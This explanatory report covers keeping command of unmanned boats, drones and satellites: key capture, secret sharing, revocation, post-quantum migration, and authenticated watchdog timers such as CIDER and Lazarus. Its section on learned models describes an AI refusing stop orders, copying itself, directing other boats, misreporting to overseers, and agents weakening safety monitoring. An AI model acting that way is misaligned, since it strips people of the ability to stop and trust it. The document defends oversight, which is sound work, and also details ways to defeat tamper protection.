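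### What one captured boat gives away

An unmanned boat has no crew to destroy its keys if it is captured, so the navy should decide before departure what a captor could find on board.

| Keys on each boat | What captors gain from one boat | What the navy must do |
|---|---|---|
| One secret key shared by the fleet | The power to command all 20 boats | Replace the key on the other 19, including any out of contact |
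| A different secret key for each boat | The power to command that boat | Stop using one key |
| The navy's public key, and a secret key for the boat's replies | The power to forge that boat's reports | Ignore that boat's reports |

If each boat in a fleet of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of capture during a patrol, independently of the others, the chance that an enemy captures at least one is 33 per cent. If all the boats share one secret key, that is also the chance of losing control of the whole fleet.

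Tamper-resistant storage makes a secret key harder to extract. Barker and Barker describe the trusted platform module, a chip that holds keys and computes with them internally, so no unencrypted key ever leaves it. A dedicated chip offers some resistance to tampering, but a version built into a larger chip may offer none, and one written purely in software is no better protected than an ordinary program.

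Captors with a laboratory and several months can attack even a good chip. They can measure its power consumption while it uses the key, disturb its supply voltage so that it skips a security check, or open it and probe the circuits. If they control the boat's computer, they can use the chip to authenticate a false report that the boat has halted, without extracting the key.

A chip can erase its keys when it detects an intrusion. This requires no explosives, which the agency believed would have made automatic destruction too hazardous aboard a ship like Pueblo. But if a heavy wave sets off the sensor, the boat may lose a key it needs to recognise its owner. The designer can prevent this by having the sensor erase only the secret key for replies and keeping the owner's public key in permanent memory. The boat could then still obey a stop order, though it could not prove it had stopped.

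### Splitting the key ashore

When the boats carry public keys, an attacker's main target is the private key ashore. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into pieces, called shares, so that a chosen number of them recover the key and any smaller number give no information about it.

Suppose the navy appoints five custodians and wants any three of them to be able to issue an order. It picks a curve *q*(*x*) = *D* + *ax* + *bx*², where *D* is the key and *a* and *b* are random, and gives each custodian a different one of the values *q*(1) to *q*(5). Three points determine such a curve, just as two determine a straight line, so any three custodians can combine their values to recover *D*.

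The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime number. In a toy example, the key is 42, the prime is 97, and the random numbers are *a* = 11 and *b* = 7. The custodians receive 60, 92, 41, 4 and 78. The first three recover the key by calculating 3*q*(1) − 3*q*(2) + *q*(3) = 180 − 276 + 41 = −55, then adding 97 to get 42. The first two alone can learn only that the key is one more than the third custodian's number, wrapping round from 96 to 0. That number could be anything from 0 to 96, so the key could be too. A real key would need a far larger prime.

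Suppose the navy can reach each custodian with probability 0.9. The chance of reaching at least three of the five is 10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵, or 99.1 per cent. If an enemy has compromised each custodian with probability 0.05, its chance of obtaining at least three shares, by the same formula, is 0.12 per cent.

| Arrangement | Navy can issue an order | Enemy can issue an order |
|---|---|---|
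| One custodian | 90% | 5% |
| Five, each with a full copy | 99.999% | 23% |
| Five, any three needed | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Five, all needed | 59% | 0.00003% |

The navy can also use separate keys to set different thresholds for different orders. If any two custodians can halt the boat, the navy succeeds 99.95 per cent of the time and an enemy succeeds 2.3 per cent of the time. If new software needs four custodians, those figures fall to 92 per cent and 0.003 per cent. The higher threshold is worth having for software because forged software is more dangerous than a forged halt.

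In Shamir's scheme, the signing device assembles the complete key each time it signs. Shamir pointed out that the device holds no secret between uses, but someone who tampers with it beforehand can copy the key when the device assembles it. The navy can avoid this by giving each custodian a separate key pair and having the boat require three valid signatures. The signatures then total 192 bytes instead of 64, and take about 19 seconds to send on a link that carries 10 bytes a second.

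### When custodians fail together

All these percentages assume that the custodians fail independently. If a single attack has a 1 per cent chance of exposing all five shares, perhaps because every custodian uses the same faulty device, the enemy's chance of success rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent. Adding custodians who use the same device would not bring it below 1 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of a network failure that cuts off all five custodians reduces the navy's chance of issuing an order to 97.2 per cent.

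Key holders can also collude. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, describes how John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. By then he had recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had similar access and stayed in the Navy until 1984. The ring also included Walker's brother and son. A rule that required two people to handle each key would not have protected the keys when those two people were Walker and Whitworth.

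The official 1969 assessment of the Pueblo loss had called it unlikely that America's opponents would have both the machines and the keys, but Walker was already selling keys. According to Crypto Museum, a reference site on cipher machines, it is logical to assume that North Korea passed the captured equipment to the Soviet Union. The NSA decided not to replace one of the captured types, the KW-7, because so many units relied on it, according to Station HYPO, a blog on the history of naval codebreaking. A Soviet defector later said that Walker's material let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

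Replacing keys does not protect against a spy who also sells the new ones. Smith adds that the same insiders would have leaked even a complete change of cipher systems. The Navy did not know it had a leak until 1985. Some analysts had suspected one, but investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable operations.

One of the systems that Walker betrayed carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea, according to the abstract of Heath's thesis, *An Analysis of the Systemic Security Weaknesses of the U.S. Navy Fleet Broadcasting System* (2005), quoted in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009). The thesis found that far too many people had access to the keys and that audits could not, even in theory, detect illicit copying. Walker copied key lists and left the originals in place, so an inventory would not have shown any missing.

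Digital signatures would greatly reduce the number of people worth bribing, because technicians aboard a ship or boat would need only the public key to check that an order was authentic. Decrypting orders would still require secret keys aboard, so a spy like John Walker who sold those keys could let an enemy read the navy's orders but not forge them.

### Revocation when the boat is out of contact

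Washington could revoke Pueblo's keys within a day because it could reach the other users. Suppose instead that an enemy copies the navy's private key on day 10 of the boat's patrol, and the navy finds out on day 11. To revoke the key, the navy must get the boat to stop trusting it. Barker and Barker describe two ways to do this, in which either the owner sends out a notice or the user asks for the key's current status. Both need a working link, and the enemy can jam the navy's transmissions, pausing only to send its own orders.

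The boat will accept orders from whoever holds the stolen key, including renewals of its three-day permit, so that person can keep it running until it runs out of fuel. A time-limited permit therefore protects against a lost link only while its renewal key is safe.

One remedy is to make the key itself expire. The custodians keep a root key offline and use it each week to sign a certificate for a working key, which signs the daily orders. Each order carries the current certificate, so a boat that has been out of contact for a fortnight can still verify the order. A stolen working key then lasts a week at most. A thief could use the key to renew the boat's permit just before the key expires, which would keep the boat running for up to ten days after the theft. Requiring each permit to expire no later than its certificate would prevent this.

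Short-lived keys have drawbacks. Anyone who can turn back the boat's clock can revive an expired key. If too few custodians can meet one week, the navy cannot command any of its boats once the old certificate expires. The certificate also adds at least 100 bytes to each order, or ten seconds on the slow link.

The navy could instead load several public keys before departure, each with its own dates. On day 11 the boat would switch to the second key without a message, and a thief who had copied only the first private key would lose control. This works only if the navy stores the later private keys separately, since a thief who opens one safe may take everything in it. Preloading is much riskier with shared secret keys. Pueblo was carrying keys for February and March when North Korea captured it in January, and a navy could not replace such keys on a boat that was out of contact.

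As a last resort, the boat could carry a recovery key used only to authorize replacing all the others. The navy could use it to take back the boat after an enemy had stolen every working key, if the order reached it. A thief who obtained the private half of the recovery key could lock the navy out for good. The navy would rarely use this key, so it might not notice a theft, or might discover in an emergency that its own copy no longer worked. Barker and Barker note that replacing a compromised root key typically involves expensive physical procedures. For the patrol boat, that means bringing it into port.

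### Satellites with an emergency mode

Operators cannot retrieve most satellites, so if radiation corrupts the stored key or a ground station loses its copy, an otherwise working satellite will reject every command for the rest of its life. Some satellites therefore have an emergency mode in which they accept unencrypted commands.

Suppose a satellite that receives no valid command for seven days enters a mode that doesn't require authentication. An enemy who jams its command link for a week can then take control with an ordinary ground station, without stealing a key. Making that mode always available is worse, and leaves the satellite as exposed as OPS-SAT, the European test satellite with one protected command radio and one unprotected one.

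An emergency mode can drop encryption and still authenticate commands. Outsiders could then read the commands, but the satellite would accept only those signed with a reserve key or accompanied by a one-time code that the owner has kept in a vault. This covers the loss of the working keys, but not the loss of the reserve as well. For that case, the designer could allow a few unauthenticated commands of little use to an enemy, such as pointing the antenna at Earth or restoring a backup copy of the keys from protected memory. Commands that load new keys or software should still require authentication, because an enemy could use either to take control of the satellite.

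### When the owner disappears

A machine can outlast the government or company that holds its keys. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

NASA's ISEE-3 probe, launched in 1978, did not authenticate its commands. In 2014, long after NASA had dismantled the equipment for communicating with it, a group of volunteers, with NASA's permission, reconstructed its old commands and briefly fired its thrusters. If the probe had required authentication, the volunteers would also have needed a key that someone had kept for 36 years.

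A key split among several institutions is more likely to survive the collapse of one. A buyer could require a drone manufacturer to deposit shares with an independent agent, who would release them if the company went bankrupt, although the agent would then be another target for thieves. Using the key should require more than half the shares, so that two rival groups cannot both issue orders. If a civil war divides five custodians three to two, the three can command the fleet whether or not they represent the lawful government.

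When custodians retire, Shamir's scheme lets the navy issue a new set of shares for the same key, using a new curve, without sending the boats any message. A thief could not recover the key by combining one old share with two new ones. But three old shares still recover it, so three retired officers who had kept theirs could command the fleet until the navy changed the key itself.

If nobody inherits the keys, the boat will halt when its time-limited permit lapses. It will stay halted unless someone recovers it or its designers have let it authenticate itself.

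### Algorithms that grow old

A key can become worthless without being lost or stolen if someone finds a mathematical way to forge its signatures. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

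The statement did not name the weakened algorithms or specify how much computing power an attack would need, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The owner of a boat that uses an older type of signature therefore cannot tell from the statement whether an enemy could forge orders to the boat.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged owners of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency gave priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components that check a device's software when it starts. These may be impossible to update after purchase. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that buying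 equipment without the new protection could require "costly hardware replacement". ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support the new algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot run them. Slides from the National Cryptologic Foundation give a lead time of a decade for many systems.

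To switch a machine already in the field to a new signature method, the owner has to send the new signature-checking software while the old signature is still secure, confirm that the machine accepts orders signed the new way, and then make it reject the old way, in that order. If the owner waits too long, an enemy may forge an update first. Leaving the old method on for convenience would let the enemy keep using it. No update can remove an old check stored in permanent memory, and hostile firmware could block the change altogether.

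The new algorithms also have drawbacks. Stern (2026) lists ML-DSA-87, the long signature that would take almost eight minutes to send on the slow link, as the approved general-purpose signature for US national security systems. For software and firmware, the list has two older designs, LMS and XMSS, which rely only on one-way functions. Each of their private keys contains one-time keys that the signing device must never reuse, so it can sign only a limited number of messages. Backups are an ordinary precaution against losing a key, but if the navy restored such a device from an old backup, the device might reuse a one-time key and make forgery possible.

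The replacement algorithms may also weaken over time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that no production system used. On November 30 the company released theoretical papers, unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement, on lattices, the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA. One gives a faster quantum attack, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes Anthropic as still ranking ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available, but having less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice it uses.

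A machine that must work for 15 years could require two signatures on each software update, one made with ML-DSA and one with LMS. An enemy would have to break both schemes to forge an update, but a fault in either check would prevent the owner from updating the machine.

Some machines will not get any of these fixes in time. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's advice to isolate and monitor any system that its owner cannot fix immediately. That is practical for a server in a locked room, but a satellite has to keep its command receiver open to radio signals, and nobody can monitor a submerged drone until it surfaces.

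## What if the machine's own software will not obey?

A signature check cannot stop the patrol boat if an intruder has rewritten the software that acts on the result. That software could acknowledge a valid stop order but keep the engine running, ignore an expired permit, or report a false position. Longer keys and better signatures wouldn't help, because the intruder doesn't need to forge a signature.

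### Knowing what runs

Secure boot is the usual protection against altered software. When the boat's computer starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The firmware then checks the operating system in the same way. If a check fails, the computer will not start.

Secure boot keeps altered software from surviving a restart. It does not stop an intruder from taking over genuine software through a flaw while it is running, and a boat on patrol may not restart for 30 days. Secure boot also cannot make repairs, so if a memory fault damages the firmware at sea, the boat stays disabled until someone reaches it.

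Attestation gives the owner a cryptographic report of which software a device is running. Under DICE, an industry standard for small devices, each device holds a unique secret. Each time the device starts, trusted code computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes, and derives a key from the hash and the secret. It then blocks access to the secret and gives the firmware only the derived key. The owner sends a nonce, a number used only once, and the firmware signs it with that key. From the signature, the owner can tell which firmware the device loaded. Altered firmware receives a different key, so it cannot pass for the original. But an intruder who takes over the original firmware after it has loaded can use its key.

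Even an accurate report does not let the owner change anything. Intelsat knew for months that Galaxy 15 was not obeying commands but could not make it obey. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "dominance" for an owner's ability to dictate what software a device runs, as opposed to attestation, which only lets the owner identify that software.

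### A timer that nothing can postpone

To choose what software a device runs, the owner must first take control away from whatever is already running. Stajano and Anderson (2000), in *The Grenade Timer*, described a simple circuit that does this. They based it on the watchdog timer, a counter that working software keeps reloading. If the software crashes, the counter reaches zero and restarts the computer. Engineers developed watchdogs for industrial equipment, where electrical noise could corrupt the memory and lock up a machine. A watchdog can't restrain a malicious program, because the program can keep reloading the counter forever.

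Stajano and Anderson considered cheap devices that run other people's programs. They imagined a prepaid electricity meter that also runs a bank's program for buying credit. If that program got stuck in a loop, the meter could no longer cut off the power when the credit ran out.

Their solution was a counter that nothing, not even the operating system, can reload once it is running. A program can end its turn early but cannot extend it. When the count reaches zero, the circuit resets the processor and the operating system takes over again. They compared replacing a reloadable timer with this one to replacing a checksum, which catches only accidental errors, with a cryptographic hash, which also resists deliberate tampering.

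The circuit needs little more than an ordinary counter. But a reset achieves nothing if the malicious program has overwritten the code that runs after it, so the design also stops the program from accessing memory outside its own area while the timer counts down.

A grenade timer on the patrol boat would restart the computer at a fixed time even if nothing was wrong, because the navy could not extend the countdown.

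### How CIDER works

Only the owner can postpone the reset in CIDER, the system that Xu and colleagues built. They designed it for large numbers of connected devices, such as traffic lights and lift controllers, where sending a technician to each one would take too long.

In their definition, the owner's server, called the hub, dominates a device if it can force the device, within a bounded time, to run any code the hub chooses. For traffic lights, they suggest a bound of one hour. The code could be repaired firmware or a temporary program that flashes the red lights.

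After a reset, CIDER's own code runs before anything else. It sets up its protections and then gives the firmware control of the whole computer until the next reset. Because this trusted code and the untrusted firmware never run at the same time, CIDER doesn't need the complicated hardware that normally keeps programs apart.

CIDER first checks whether the hub currently approves the installed firmware. If not, it downloads and installs an approved version. Xu and colleagues call this gated boot. Secure boot would refuse to start the device, while authenticated boot, another common method, would start the unapproved firmware and report it.

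CIDER protects itself with latches, hardware locks that software can close but only a reset can open. One latch blocks all access to the device's secret, and another prevents changes to CIDER's code. Even firmware that controls the entire processor can't reopen them.

The last component is the authenticated watchdog timer. At each start, CIDER sets the countdown, for example to one day, and gives the timer the hub's public key. Nobody can restart the timer or change the key until the next reset. To postpone the reset, the firmware gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the hub with an attestation. If the hub approves, it returns a deferral ticket containing the nonce, a number of seconds and a signature covering both. The firmware passes the ticket to the timer, which checks it and adds the seconds to the countdown.

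The firmware carries the messages but can't forge a ticket or reuse an old one. If it crashes, stops relaying messages or loses its connection, the countdown reaches zero and the computer resets. On the patrol boat, this would move enforcement of the three-day permit out of the software an intruder is most likely to control.

The navy would have to cap the total time the hub grants, because each ticket adds to the countdown. Otherwise, hostile firmware could request twenty 24-hour tickets during one contact and run for almost three weeks. A boat that only listens cannot request tickets, so it would need hash-chain codes instead, and a timer whose clock keeps running through resets.

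Contacting the hub at every start would be slow, so the firmware can fetch a boot ticket in advance that approves one restart. But firmware that already holds a ticket can survive one more reset after the navy stops issuing them. If the timer had 72 hours left at that point, and each restart set it to 24 hours, hostile firmware could last 96 hours instead of 72.

### Recovering a boat from hostile firmware

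Suppose the boat's timer never holds more than 72 hours, and an intruder takes over the firmware on day 10 of the patrol. The compromised firmware has no boot ticket.

1. The intruder now controls the radio, the engine and the weapons, and can ignore stop orders. The latches closed when the boat last started, so the intruder cannot alter CIDER's code or read the device's secret. The timer keeps counting.
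2. On day 11 the navy notices that the boat is off course. CIDER doesn't detect intrusions, so this step depends on people or on other tools. The navy stops issuing tickets and prepares repaired firmware.
3. By day 14 at the latest, the timer reaches zero and resets the computer. The latches open, and CIDER's code runs from a clean state.
4. CIDER finds no boot ticket. It closes the latches, starts the timer again with a short countdown, and runs a separate recovery module that contacts the navy.
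5. The recovery module downloads the signed firmware, saves it and resets the computer.
6. CIDER checks the signature on the saved firmware, installs it and resets again. The recovery module then obtains a boot ticket, and after one more reset the boat starts its repaired firmware.

The recovery module is separate because software that handles network traffic is large and exposed to attack. CIDER treats the module as untrusted, like the firmware. An intruder who breaks into the module controls the boat only until the countdown ends, seconds or minutes later. But the intruder may be able to break in again after each reset, until someone blocks the attack on the network or the owner manages to install a repaired module.

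### What the tests showed

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on three boards, ranging from a small computer that can run Windows to a microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of working memory.

| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $240 | $35, plus $120 for a base board | $15 |
| Start without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start with a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
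| Start without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.5 s |
| Start with a forced update | 15.6 s | 20.8 s | 30.2 s |
| Slowdown with a renewal every minute | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |

With a renewal every five minutes, the slowdown was at most 0.16 per cent. Ordinary software ran normally on all three boards, although the longest test lasted only 24 hours.

CIDER's timer runs on a separate microcontroller that cost less than $3 in bulk, and simpler chips could bring the estimated price below $1. The timer needs about 200 lines of code plus a 3,600-line cryptographic library that its developers had mathematically proved correct. CIDER as a whole has about 23,000 lines of code, much of it ordinary driver and networking code.

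The latches took more work than the timer. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, which would have opened the latch that protected CIDER's code. Xu and colleagues closed this gap with a second lock that opens only with a secret number. On the Raspberry Pi, resetting the processor didn't reset the storage chip, so they soldered on a wire to carry the reset signal.

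A 30-second restart hardly matters to a boat in open water, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel more than 800 metres without its flight computer. Cooperative firmware can put the machine into a safe state before the reset, but an aircraft with hostile firmware would need a separate controller to keep it level.

The forced update in these tests was also only 4 kilobytes. On a link that carries 10 bytes a second, it would take about seven minutes to send, and a 100-megabyte update would take 116 days. The navy should therefore store a clean copy of the firmware on the boat before departure.

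### Which assumptions fail in enemy waters?

Xu and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access to the device, that the hub is secure, that the hardware and the most critical code work correctly, and that nobody can block the network indefinitely. These assumptions are reasonable for a city's traffic lights, but several fail for a warship.

The network assumption fails first. Xu and colleagues support it with a finding by the security company Symantec that, in one quarter of 2015, fewer than 1 per cent of attacks that flooded networks with traffic lasted more than 24 hours. Internet providers can filter out such a flood, but they can't stop an enemy from jamming a radio link.

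Jamming prevents the navy from choosing what replaces the hostile firmware, so the boat no longer meets the definition of dominance. But the timer needs no message to expire, so it still takes control of the boat away from the intruder's firmware.

The next step depends on the machine's fallback. Xu and colleagues say that a simple sensor can wait until the hub is reachable again. For a lift, they suggest a safe mode, which is a reduced version of the firmware kept in protected storage. The lift keeps running with its network connection off, and its controller occasionally restarts to try the hub again. The patrol boat's safe mode could lock the weapons and steer for an anchorage, trying to reach the navy at each contact hour. A jammer could also force a healthy boat into this mode, just as it can make any permit lapse.

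Captors with physical access can defeat CIDER completely. They can cut the single wire through which the timer resets the main computer, or replace the timer or the storage chip.

The navy's hub may be in a guarded building, but its signing key becomes an even better target. A thief who obtained it could force new firmware onto every boat within the time limit. The thief could also replace the hub's public key, which CIDER allows so that a device can change owners.

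### Lazarus

Two of CIDER's designers, Manuel Huber and Marcus Peinado, also worked on its successor, Lazarus. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) aimed to bring dominance to cheap microcontrollers and to deal with attackers who would rather ruin a device than control it.

CIDER's timer was a microcontroller much like the small devices CIDER might protect, and its storage latches needed chips that such devices usually lack. Lazarus replaces both with software in a protected part of the processor, where the normal firmware cannot alter it. This software builds a long countdown from the chip's ordinary watchdog timer, which can run for only a few minutes. For a ten-minute limit with a one-minute watchdog, it reloads the watchdog ten times and then lets it expire, unless a valid ticket arrives first.

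An attacker could also wear out the memory by writing to it constantly, or put the processor into a deep sleep that stops the timer. Lazarus routes the firmware's access to the memory, power and watchdog controls through the protected software, which blocks any sleep state that would stop the timer and resets the device if it detects abuse. The developer has to set a limit on memory writes that suits the device's normal work.

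Lazarus can also update most of its recovery code. Under standard DICE, changing that code gives the device a new identity, which the owner cannot match to the old one. Lazarus adds a second secret, shared with the hub before deployment, that lets the device prove it is the same device and has installed the update.

On a low-cost NXP microcontroller, renewing the timer every minute slowed the processor by 0.8 per cent, and renewing it daily by 0.001 per cent. A restart with a forced update of 58 kilobytes took less than 16 seconds.

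Lazarus assumes that nobody can break into its protected software. If someone did, the timer would be compromised too, because both run on the same processor. A navy can afford to put a separate chip in each boat, so CIDER's design suits it better. Lazarus's restrictions on sleep states and memory writes would still be useful, since a worn-out memory chip could prevent recovery on either system.

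### The 2024 analysis

In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) found that neither scheme provides "unconditional" recovery. Xu and colleagues had promised it for CIDER, and the Lazarus paper made a similar claim.

The recovery scheme can fail in two ways. An attacker who controls part of the network between the device and the hub can corrupt the tickets. The device then resets, fails to get a valid ticket and resets again, for as long as the attack continues. A flaw in the software that the scheme relies on can have the same effect, because an attack on the running software then keeps the device from renewing its timer and can prevent recovery. The owner can't easily tell which problem has occurred, although the first calls for action on the network and the second for a software update.

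They demonstrated both problems on Lazarus. CIDER's code is not public, so their conclusion about it rests on its similar design.

The criticism of the network assumption partly concerns how long an attack can last. Both schemes were designed to accept temporary interruptions, and Huber and colleagues cited evidence that attacks typically last less than 48 hours. Al Atiiq (2025), in *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection*, a dissertation that includes the full 2024 paper, replies that a pacemaker or a reactor controller could not wait that long. For an armed boat with hostile firmware, endless resets are bad, but not as bad as leaving the intruder in control.

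Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's redesign adds two startup modes. After a reset caused by missing tickets, the device enters a verification mode, in which separate code tries to fetch a ticket. If this succeeds, the network is working and the main software is probably at fault, so the hub can order an update. If it fails, the device enters a minimal mode, in which it performs only essential tasks and no longer needs tickets. It returns to normal operation only when the link works again and the hub confirms this. Each time the link recovers, the device waits longer before trying to return, so that an attacker can't make it switch back and forth rapidly.

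In a one-hour test under network attack, Lazarus operated for 59.83 seconds (1.66 per cent of the time) and the new design for 3,598.31 seconds (99.95 per cent), counting minimal operation as uptime. The new design also lost full operation after about a minute, so almost all of the gain came from its minimal mode, which in the prototype meant taking and storing sensor readings. Both earlier papers had suggested a safe mode for lost connections, but the Lazarus prototype tested here did not have one. The test therefore shows the value of a safe mode more than the value of the rest of the redesign.

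Al Atiiq calls the result "best effort dominance". The owner controls the device while genuine messages get through, and the device acts on its own when they don't. This is sensible for an air-quality sensor, but on an armed boat it would let a jammer remove the timer's deadline. The boat's minimal mode would need locked weapons and a final time limit that still applies when contact is lost.

The prototype also kept its verification code in unprotected memory because the protected memory was too small. Al Atiiq says that a real device must protect that code. The redesign added 23,209 lines of code, most of which run only during an attack, and any of them could contain new flaws.

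In *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices*, Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues (2021) extend dominance to devices that several organisations share. They distinguish strong dominance from weak dominance, which works only if another owner cooperates. For example, a research institute with a program on the navy's boat could force the replacement of that program if the navy's system allowed it, and the navy could still recover the whole boat. Their prototype relies on about 600,000 lines of trusted code, compared with CIDER's 23,000, and they acknowledge that a compromise of that code would end remote recovery.

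ACFA, a 2023 system, addresses detection, which CIDER leaves to the owner. According to Al Atiiq, ACFA records the order in which a program's instructions run and guarantees that the owner receives the record even if the device's software is hostile. This guarantee, too, depends on a working link.

Al Atiiq knew of no public record of anyone using CIDER, Lazarus or a similar system outside the laboratory. One reason is that manufacturers use different chips and protected zones, so a developer has to adapt the recovery software to each device. Many manufacturers also keep their operating systems closed.

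### Compromise before delivery

These schemes assume that the device was sound when its owner first switched it on. Huber and colleagues treat the place where a device receives its keys as secure. An enemy with an agent at a supplier could tamper with the patrol boat before the navy takes delivery.

If the agent hides malicious code in the main firmware, the manufacturer may sign the firmware without noticing. Secure boot then accepts it, and attestation reports the expected fingerprint because the approved version contains the malicious code. The hub therefore keeps issuing tickets. The code may do nothing until a certain date or radio signal, so trials in port could miss it. Dominance still helps because, once someone finds the code, the navy can replace the firmware on every boat it can reach without recalling the fleet.

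The navy has no such remedy if the agent has tampered with the recovery system itself. A timer might accept tickets signed with a second, secret key, or the factory might have loaded someone else's public key beside the navy's. A test with the navy's own tickets would succeed in both cases.

The boat also contains many smaller computers, for example in its radio, engine controller and navigation receiver. Each runs its own firmware, and resetting the main computer may leave the others untouched. The Lazarus prototype had this weakness in its Wi-Fi chip, which ran its own firmware and was a model that others had broken into before. Huber and colleagues disabled the chip's update connection but acknowledged that a flaw in its firmware might still let an attacker cut the device off from the network.

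The navy can reduce these risks by buying the timer and the main computer from different suppliers. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.25 per cent chance that both were. A compromised timer could still halt a healthy boat, so using two suppliers protects against missed stops but not false ones. The timer is also much easier to inspect than the main computer, since it needs only a few thousand lines of code.

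The timer could cut the power to the weapons' firing circuit and close the engine's fuel valve, rather than only reset the computer. The stop would then work even if every other computer on the boat were hostile. Marshall and Everson's kill switch for drones worked on the same principle, with a relay in the flight controller's power wire. The navy could test the timer by withholding tickets from randomly chosen boats in port, although this would not reveal one built to fail only after a secret signal.

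### When a learned model is in charge

Software can also disobey without an intruder. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules written by a programmer. If such a model commands the boat, it may reject a genuine stop order because halting conflicts with the mission, or interpret "halt" as "halt after this task". In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

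Secure boot and attestation would not flag a boat whose model disobeys a signed order, because the boat is running exactly the model that the navy approved. The signature proves who sent the order but does not affect how the model interprets it.

When the tickets stop, a timer below the software cuts the power or resets the computer. The shutdown doesn't depend on how the model processes the order or ranks it against the mission. It works the same way against an intruder and a disobedient model, because neither can override the timer. For this to work, the model must have no access to the signing key and no control over the timer's power supply.

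The navy still has to decide whether to withhold the tickets, and it may base that decision on the model's own reports. If those reports describe a normal patrol, the navy will keep renewing the tickets. Independent evidence, such as a satellite image or a position from a separate tracker, is therefore as important as the timer.

Resetting the computer reloads the same model, which may disobey again, so the boat needs a different program to run, such as a simple one with fixed rules that steers it to an anchorage. If the model has copied itself to another computer or given instructions to other boats, stopping it on this computer won't stop the copy or the other boats. The model can also still use every power the boat gives it until the countdown ends. With a 72-hour timer, it could fire every missile aboard unless a separate lock limits how many it can launch.

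## What goes wrong when a machine can authenticate only itself?

An owner can use an authenticated timer to regain control of a machine with hostile software, provided that the machine still accepts the owner's signature. Suppose instead that the patrol boat can authenticate only itself. It runs exactly the software the navy approved and can verify this, and it may also recognise the other boats in its fleet by their keys. But no order from outside passes its checks, whether it comes from an enemy or from the navy.

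### How a machine gets into this state

When a boat can no longer authenticate orders, often no enemy is involved. A false alarm from a tamper sensor might erase the key the boat uses to check orders. The last of its preloaded keys might expire before the navy can supply another. A dead receiver has the same effect because the boat gets no orders to check. The government that held the private key might also no longer exist.

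Designers can cause the problem too. They might let boats that stay at sea for months issue and replace each other's keys, so that the group can exclude a captured boat without waiting for the shore. If the boats can also replace the key they use to check the navy's orders, they may all stop accepting orders signed with the navy's private key. Or a designer worried about theft might have a boat reject every outside message as a forgery once it detects signs that a key has been stolen. The boat would then also reject the message announcing a new key.

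If the boat needs renewals from shore, it stops when its permit lapses, and the navy cannot reverse this false stop by radio. A machine that has no expiring permit, or can renew its own, is more dangerous because it keeps going.

### The last mission continues

Galaxy 15, the communications satellite that stopped responding to Intelsat's commands in April 2010, had no such limit. The fault was in its command equipment and had nothing to do with keys, but the result was the same. In AMSAT's *'Zombie-sat' and the clever orbital dance*, a BBC article reposted to a mailing list, an industry expert suggests that the failure left the satellite in the last mode it was commanded into, which was full power.

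Intelsat had moved its customers to another satellite, so the transmissions no longer served anyone. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* compares the satellite to an open microphone, because it could pick up and rebroadcast signals meant for others as it drifted. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) reports that on December 6, interference from Galaxy 15 briefly interrupted a satellite feed to the US National Weather Service.

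After the failure, Intelsat had no more control over the satellite than an outsider. SpaceNews reported that on May 3 the company spent about 30 minutes sending stronger signals designed to make the satellite's power system malfunction, but the payload stayed on. Intelsat could try this only briefly because such signals could endanger nearby satellites.

Galaxy 15 failed again in 2022, with Intelsat's 21-day shutdown rule in place. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat turns off broadcast payload for wayward Galaxy 15 satellite* reports that it first had trouble on August 10, recovered briefly on August 14 and stopped responding again the next day. The payload stopped transmitting on August 31, 21 days after the first failure. Intelsat said it had turned the payload off, but Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) says it shut down automatically. The second account is more likely,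 since Intelsat had told regulators to expect an automatic shutdown on that date. Either way, transmissions ended within three weeks, compared with more than eight months in 2010. The satellite still drifted towards other satellites' positions, because the rule did not address its movement.

### A soldier who took real messages for forgeries

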